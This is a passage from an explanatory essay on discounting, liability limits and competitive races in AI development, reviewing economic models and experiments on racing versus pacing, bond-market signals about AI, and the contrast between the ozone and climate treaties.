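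Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leaseholds sold for 10 to 15 per cent less than comparable freeholds. A buyer of a £400,000 freehold was therefore paying £40,000 to £60,000 for rents that would begin a century later. If the discount rate were 5 percentage points higher than the annual growth in rents, those rents would be worth about £2,700. The prices imply a gap of only about 2 points and a discount rate below 2.6 per cent.

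That rate has to cover impatience, the riskiness of rents and any chance that there will be no tenants. It is low enough to make many investments with distant returns worthwhile. A follow-up, *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimated that the discount rate on property falls steeply as the horizon lengthens and reaches 2.6 per cent beyond 100 years.

The finding became less secure when Silva and Szumilo (2026) repeated the British analysis with public records in *Rates of discount past*. They found the same basic relationship between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they compared leases that had started with the same length, or homes in the same building. In the original study, the relationship had held in both comparisons. Shorter leases may be more common in less attractive buildings, in which case part of the discount has nothing to do with time. If buyers don't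 care whether a lease has 100 or 900 years left, they must be discounting the distant future at a rate much higher than 2.6 per cent. Silva and Szumilo still regard the original figures as the best estimates available.

Buyers of freeholds have a reason to pay for the extra years if they expect the next buyer to pay for them too, even if they don't care about the people who will live there in 2130. Human survival doesn't offer investors this incentive, because they can't resell it.

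### A trillion-dollar company and a 1 per cent risk

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion if it launches a new product safely and $970 billion if it doesn't launch. The product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year. The disaster would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of damage, roughly the world's annual output.

If it launches, the company is worth 0.99 × $1 trillion on average, or $990 billion. That is $20 billion more than if it holds back, so its shareholders gain. The expected damage to everyone else is 1 per cent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. Everything happens within a year, and the company would make the same choice at a discount rate of zero, so impatience doesn't explain the decision.

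Making the company pay for the harm it causes would help only up to a point. A court can't collect more than the company owns, and limited liability means that its shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

| Damage to others | Expected damage at a 1% chance | Most the company can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
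| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

Liability gives the company in the table the right incentive in the first two rows. BP survived the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid about $65 billion for it, which gave other oil companies a strong reason to prevent spills. Once the damage passes $1 trillion, the company in the table has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

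The same limit holds back spending on precautions. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth about $500 billion to the world but only $5 billion to the company. If it cost $15 billion, the company wouldn't buy it, especially if a rival was about to launch a similar product anyway.

Insurance lets a company cover more damage than it could alone, but the insurer can't pay out more than it has. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability.

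Large investment funds have a broader interest because they own part of almost every listed company. A fund with 5 per cent of the company in the example would gain $1 billion on average from the launch. If a fifth of the $100 trillion in damage fell on other listed companies in which it held 5 per cent, its expected loss would be $10 billion. Such a fund should oppose the launch, but it would have to discover the danger first, and it would pay for the investigation while every other fund shared the benefit. It also has no financial stake in the other four-fifths of the damage.

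Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called climate change the "tragedy of the horizon" in a 2015 speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He said its worst effects would fall beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the planning horizons of central banks, which look two or three years ahead for monetary policy and about a decade ahead for financial stability. By the time climate change threatened financial stability, he warned, it might be too late to prevent.

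Carney wanted companies to disclose their exposure to climate risks so that investors could price them. That should work well for a coal company whose reserves may become worthless, because its own shareholders would bear the loss. Disclosure does much less about the harm that burning the coal causes to other people. Carney said that the present generation has "no direct incentive to fix" costs that fall on later ones. This describes an externality, which would remain even if investors and companies looked further ahead.

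### Do interest rates show what investors expect from AI?

Betting markets can't directly price the risk of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out would sell for nothing, however likely extinction was, because the buyer wouldn't be alive to collect.

A loan avoids this problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The interest rate is about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and someone who expects the world to end should be happy to borrow at that rate.

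Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to the bond market in a 2023 essay, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Ramsey's formula with the hazard rate, h, added is

r = ρ + h + ηg

People save less if they expect AI to kill them, as in Growiec and Prettner's paradox, or to make them rich. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract money, so real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk would add a percentage point to the real rate. An increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year would add 12 points if η is 1.5.

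Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5 per cent in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, for good or ill. Either such AI was further away than many people in the field believed, or the market was wrong and people who knew better could profit.

Profiting from a bet that interest rates will rise is harder than it sounds. The bet succeeds only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money, and few people can borrow for thirty years at the rate a government pays. Expectations about AI could also push rates down, because people who fear losing their jobs may save more.

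More basically, the bond market can reveal only large risks. A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move rates by more than that within weeks. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors didn't think catastrophe was likely and near, but they are no evidence against a smaller risk that would still justify Shulman and Thornley's package.

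By 2025 the same kind of bond paid around 2.5 per cent. Rising expectations about AI could have contributed, but so could government deficits and the end of a long period of very low central bank rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing expectations of either doom or explosive growth should raise them. In their economic model, the fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. The study covers only a few releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

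Even if investors believed in the danger and interest rates rose as a result, the higher rates wouldn't give anyone a financial reward for reducing it. They would make borrowing more expensive for AI developers, but also for vaccine factories and every other project with a distant return. A laboratory that found a way to make AI much safer would still earn only what its customers were willing to pay.

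## Does competition make even patient developers take shared risks?

A laboratory that spends a year making its AI safer may lose its lead, because a rival can spend that year building a more powerful system. This can discourage even patient developers from delaying. Suppose two companies value profits in 2040 as highly as profits today, and each would accept a year's delay if the other did too. Each may still refuse to wait alone, because the other would take the market and the danger would remain.

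In several models of this situation, economists compare racing, which means developing a technology as fast as possible, with pacing, which means developing it only as fast as safeguards improve. They reach different conclusions about how much danger self-interested companies will accept, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether rivals can respond to each other.

### A race with a single decision

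*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential early model of several teams competing to build a transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, and a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

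How much risk teams will take depends on their enmity, e, which also runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. All teams choose once, at the same time, so discount rates don't affect their choices.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, in units where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability. If the leader keeps its safety level at s, the second team can overtake it only by letting its own safety level fall below s − Δ.

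1. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
2. Losing is worth (1 − e)s.
3. The second team therefore accepts defeat if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can keep a safety of Δ/e and no more. When enmity is total, its safety equals its lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams and better information about capabilities can each raise the danger. The table shows both effects when enmity is total and each team has a random capability between 0 and 1.

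| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no one's capability, including their own | Chance of disaster if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the leader usually has a closer rival and must give up more safety to stay ahead. Information about rivals' progress also increases the risk. A team that can't tell how close the race is will keep some precautions because it may be far enough ahead to win with them, but one that knows a rival is just behind will drop almost all of them.

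Reducing the enmity between two well-informed teams from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. One way to make losing less painful is a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits.

### Can a shared danger cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more pessimistically that even an enormous danger won't slow the race. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize, but a catastrophe would harm both.

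Suppose the prize is worth 50, and whoever deploys first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. A player who expects the rival to deploy tomorrow, and waits, has an expected loss of 100. Deploying today carries the same expected loss but adds an expected gain of 45 from the 90 per cent chance of winning the prize. Deploying first would still be better by 45 if each player stood to lose a million, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys first.

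Tan points out that this holds however patient the players are. It also implies that smaller disasters, which might serve as warnings, won't deter anyone as long as the winner still takes everything.

The risk cancels out only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system regardless. If a delay gives safety research time to reduce the risk, or leads the rival to wait as well, the risk no longer cancels out. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers players who haven't yet started racing, whereas Tan considers players who already have. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one developer's restraint can still influence another's.

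### A race in which rivals respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for that influence in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, that is faster than pausing but slower than racing.

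The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, λ, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard can be constant or grow as the frontier moves further ahead of safety.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns yearly profits of

e^(αA − βB)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If α is 0.14 and β is 0.04, a firm's profits rise by roughly 14 per cent when it gains one unit of capability and fall by about 4 per cent when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they gain the same amount of capability.

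Suppose they start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If they pace together, their profits grow by g(α − β) a year without danger. If they race together, profits grow by α − β a year but could end at any moment, so the firms discount them at r + λ instead of r. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, grows at a constant rate and continues forever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. So

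- pacing together is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- racing together is worth 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing together is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger that firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10, the cutoff is 5 per cent a year. At that cutoff, with a discount rate of 15 per cent, either course is worth ten times current yearly profits.

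This is a high tolerance for danger, since a hazard of 5 per cent a year means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. On these numbers, two firms that expected a 20 per cent chance of disaster within five years, or about 4.4 per cent a year, would still prefer to race. Like the trillion-dollar company with the risky product, they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society.

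### Why agreeing that pacing is better may not be enough

When the hazard is above 5 per cent a year, both firms would be better off pacing together, but they could still end up racing. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 7 per cent a year when α is 0.14.

Whether pacing is worthwhile for the leading firm depends on what its rival does. Suppose the hazard is 6 per cent and the leader paces for a year while its rival races. The leader gives up half a unit of capability, which lowers all its later profits by about 7 per cent, to avoid a 6 per cent chance of losing everything, so it does better to race. If the rival paces too, it also gives up half a unit. The leader then loses only about 5 per cent, and pacing becomes worthwhile.

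| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms can end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 6% a year | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 8% a year | 7.7 | 10 | Pacing only |

In the 3 per cent case, no promise to pace can hold forever, because either firm would gain by racing no matter what the other did. In the 6 per cent case, firms can keep to a steady pace if each will race forever once the other starts racing. Neither then has a reason to race first, so they need no law or treaty, but each must trust that the other has started pacing and will continue. The model does not cover how firms could get from racing to pacing.

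"Pacing only" also has an exception when capabilities are already well above the safety threshold. Stopping then doesn't end the danger, because the existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. At a hazard of 8 per cent, firms that are level with each other will wait if safety needs less than about 2.3 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they will race on, because waiting would expose them to the danger for years without any growth in profits to compensate. The same two firms could therefore cooperate early in a technology's development and fail to do so later.

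Faster safety research makes the technology safer and also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of 50 per cent, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 7 per cent to 2 and 2.8 per cent. Firms at the threshold then give up so little growth by pacing that even a modest danger outweighs the loss.

### What patience changes

The discount rate, r, appears in neither cutoff. When the hazard is constant, extremely patient firms race under the same conditions as impatient ones, because patient firms give more weight to both the future profits from racing and the disasters that could end those profits.

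Patience does matter if the danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety, because the greatest danger then comes later. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for every year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard like this into the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and compare it with the same cutoffs of 5 and 7 per cent.

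| Firms' discount rate | Equivalent constant hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.4% | Racing only |
| 15% | 6.4% | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 7.3% | Pacing only |

So impatience can determine whether firms race or pace, and a reform that made investors or managers more patient could help. But even patient firms can be in the middle row, where each would prefer to pace but races because it expects the other to race.

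### Does it help to see what rivals are doing?

In the one-shot race, teams that knew more about each other took greater risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes pacing easier. These results are compatible because a team in a one-shot race can use the information only to work out how many precautions it must drop to win, while a firm in a continuing race can use it to notice and respond when a rival speeds up.

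Fudenberg and Koh represent secrecy as a fixed lag between a firm developing a model internally and releasing it. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 5.2 per cent, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than about a year. At 6 per cent, it can survive a lag of more than six years, because a race would be worse for both firms. Below 5 per cent, pacing does not last even without a lag, and above 7 per cent it can last however long the lag is.

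Independent evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. This would help most when the danger is just large enough for both firms to want to pace themselves.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure how much of the hurry to develop AI comes from rivalry. Gan models three laboratories through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. Racing labs devote 50 per cent and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that period.

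Those three numbers are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. The model calculates that a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. A month that lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01 is worth 1 per cent. Under the common rule, a month has to be worth only 0.25 per cent, which is the labs' monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands about 8.3 per cent, for three reasons:

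- It discounts later rewards, which accounts for 0.25 points.
- It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. This adds 0.5 points.
- By arriving earlier, it improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. This contest adds 7.5 points.

Impatience therefore accounts for only about 3 per cent of what a racing lab demands.

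The contest looks less dominant when Gan removes the other cause first and recalculates the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first cuts that chance from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to the 6 per cent under the common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much danger for the same chance of a prize.

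| Contest's share of the gap in catastrophe probability | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, then, the externality matters more than the contest on average.

The size of the contest effect is partly assumed. Gan had no data on how strongly a head start improves a lab's chances, so he chose the value that makes racing labs devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research. With that value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small, would therefore be counted as an effect of rivalry.

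The conclusion about impatience depends on an assumed discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Without the contest, labs would have to discount the future at nearly 40 per cent a year to move this fast. That rate is high for an established company, but start-up investors sometimes demand such returns.

Labs could also be hurrying because they think the danger is low, rather than because they are competing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value placed on winning the contest would make labs choose 50 per cent of full speed, because ordinary discounting and the externality already push them to go faster. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5 to 10 per cent, though the surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed. Labs that share those estimates may hurry even without a prize for winning.

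### What one laboratory, or an audit, can achieve

The common rule nearly halts the labs' research, cutting its share of their computing power from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the best version would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If only one lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. With four or five labs, each has more rivals to beat, and they all race as fast as the model allows.

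Gan applies the model to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab gains as much as before by arriving early. But if audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the extra safety by racing harder. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance would be 4 per cent.

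Gan finds, surprisingly, that complete openness would slow labs to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. If every lab published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of advancing the shared frontier. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

A voluntary pledge to go slower would also fail in Gan's model, but the model's setup makes that result almost inevitable. Its labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can last when such responses are possible. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in 18 months is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 92 per cent a year, many times higher than either cutoff in the earlier example. For racing to remain an equilibrium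 at that level, with safety advancing at half speed, a year of racing would have to multiply a firm's profits more than sixfold if its rival stood still. Gan's labs would therefore race only if the prize were enormous or they had no confidence that rivals would return their restraint.

### How people behave in a pretend race

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals and risk as these models suppose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, of whom 340 completed the race. In pairs, they played companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

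| Own choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

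Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they were not. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

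The rules may explain part of this. If two players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each gets 59 points. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright with 110.4 points and has only a 10 per cent chance of losing them, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Players therefore had little reason to avoid a single risky move, because the maximum risk applied only to those who chose Unsafe in every round.

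The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is weak evidence that people respond to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. More than two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of those in the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

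Participants responded more clearly to each other. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it too were roughly twice as high. This fits the idea that restraint depends on expecting restraint in return. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern by exploring the data afterwards, and it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

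Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to rivalry. People playing alone might also have taken chances for more points. A setback also hurt only the winner, while the loser kept what they had earned, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people will risk a catastrophe that would ruin everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Models with similar rates of Unsafe choices reacted very differently to risk and to their rivals. Some could state the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, and presenting the game differently could alter models' choices even when the rules stayed the same. AI players are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in studies of such races.

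### When firms disagree about the danger

The firms in these models know how dangerous the race is, and they agree about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they also know exactly where the safety threshold lies and how fast it is rising. Real developers don't know either of these things, and a firm that believes its systems are still below the threshold sees no reason to slow down, even if it is willing to pace its development.

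Disagreement about the hazard can prevent pacing even when one firm is very worried. If, in the earlier example, one firm thinks the hazard is 8 per cent a year and the other thinks it is 3 per cent, the second firm would rather race whatever the first one does. Once the two are level, the worried firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its less worried rival sets the frontier and so decides how much risk everyone takes.

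Developers are likely to disagree widely about the danger, given that the median specialist and the median superforecaster gave estimates more than sevenfold apart for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The people who run AI companies may be less worried than average, since anyone who thought the work too dangerous could have chosen another career. But some may have joined because they were worried and hoped to do the work more safely.

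Experts regard rivalry itself as a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that such competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were.

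That is about 3.6 per cent a year, which is below the 5 per cent at which the two firms in the example would want to pace. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A developer might survive many disasters of that size, especially if a rival had caused them, so the hazard to its own profits would be even lower.

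## Why was ozone depletion controlled sooner than climate change?

The same governments, voters and stock markets dealt with both ozone depletion and climate change, so comparing the two provides evidence from outside models and laboratory games. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that both problems also require people to pay now for benefits that go largely to future generations. Sixteen years after the first scientific warning, governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals that destroy ozone, but in 2025 greenhouse gas emissions were still close to their record level. If short time horizons were the main obstacle, the two cases should have had similar outcomes, unless the harm from ozone loss was much closer in time.

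### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light:

1. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere.
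2. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂).
4. The chlorine then gives up that oxygen atom to another loose one, which makes more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to attack again.

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. But in 1974 nobody had observed any thinning.

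DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued that regulation should wait for better evidence. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Many American consumers stopped buying aerosols, and the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. The ban was fairly easy because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam, and in 1980 companies formed a lobby group to oppose further limits. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes soon afterwards, when new rules began to look unlikely.

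In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna to cooperate on ozone, but they set no limits. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s, an "ozone hole" that no model had predicted.

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and researchers were flying through it that month to take the measurements that largely settled the question. So governments accepted costs based on a theory and an unexplained observation, before anyone could attribute a death to ozone depletion. They agreed on a complete phase-out in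 1990, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

### What kept countries in the treaty

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs while benefiting from other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer. The protocol discouraged this by restricting trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, between members and non-members.

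Suppose such a ban applies among 100 similar countries. Joining the treaty costs each country $3 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts, and each country's trade in the affected goods is worth $100,000 a year per partner. A country that joins can trade with the members but loses its trade with everyone else. If 50 others have joined, a country would gain $5 million of trade by joining and lose $4.9 million. The net gain of $100,000 is less than the cost of joining, so it stays out. If 65 have joined, it would gain $6.5 million and lose $3.4 million. The net gain of $3.1 million exceeds the cost, so every remaining country has a reason to join.

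Such a treaty therefore needs a critical mass of members. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The threat to stop trading with non-members was also believable, because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to non-members.

Trade restrictions weren't enough to persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol, because both wanted cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause ozone depletion. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. Members are still paying for it. They adopted its budget for 2027 to 2029 at their meeting in November 2026, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*.

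Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the last full scientific assessment, in 2022. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

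The ozone hole still varies a lot from year to year. In 2025 it was among the smallest since the early 1990s, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it reached 10.5 million square miles in September 2026 because of unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

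A loophole is also slowing the recovery, because the protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of these substances would escape. More than that is escaping. These emissions and space debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

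### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein argues that the United States responded differently to the ozone and climate treaties because of what each offered it. His ozone figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which expected controls to prevent more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, he uses figures from an economic model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

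| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 0.04 |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the two sets of figures differ by far too much for that to matter. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, so it faced no free-rider problem. It could then press other countries to join without making its own cuts depend on theirs.

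The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and set no limits for developing countries. The United States would have paid much of the cost, while most of the benefit would have gone to other countries. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and no president submitted Kyoto for ratification.

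Economists disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol was worthwhile for the world. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest, whereas Nordhaus and Boyer found a net loss. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, doubted that cost-benefit analysis could settle such questions. Magraw (2008) also argued that Sunstein had underestimated how much wider the climate problem is than ozone depletion, given that many more activities cause it.

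Britain's behaviour supports Sunstein's general point. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American position. Americans are unlikely to have been more patient than the British about ozone depletion but less patient about climate change. But British industry exported CFCs, and Britain was already replacing coal with cheaper gas in the 1990s, which made its climate targets easier to meet.

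National costs don't fully explain which countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada ratified it in 2002 even though meeting its target would be expensive. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares Canada, Japan, Russia and the European Union, which had ratified, with the United States and Australia, which had not. Besides costs, it considers politicians' principles, political institutions and what each government expected to gain at elections.

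### Why Kyoto couldn't enforce itself

Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol committed Canada to little. A country that missed its emissions target by 10 million tonnes had to cut an extra 13 million tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next target, so it could demand an easier one or leave. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it faced no penalty.

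The economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty between sovereign states must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he credits the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone to credible sanctions, sound rules for compliance and a clear goal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a goal, but countries lost nothing by staying out.

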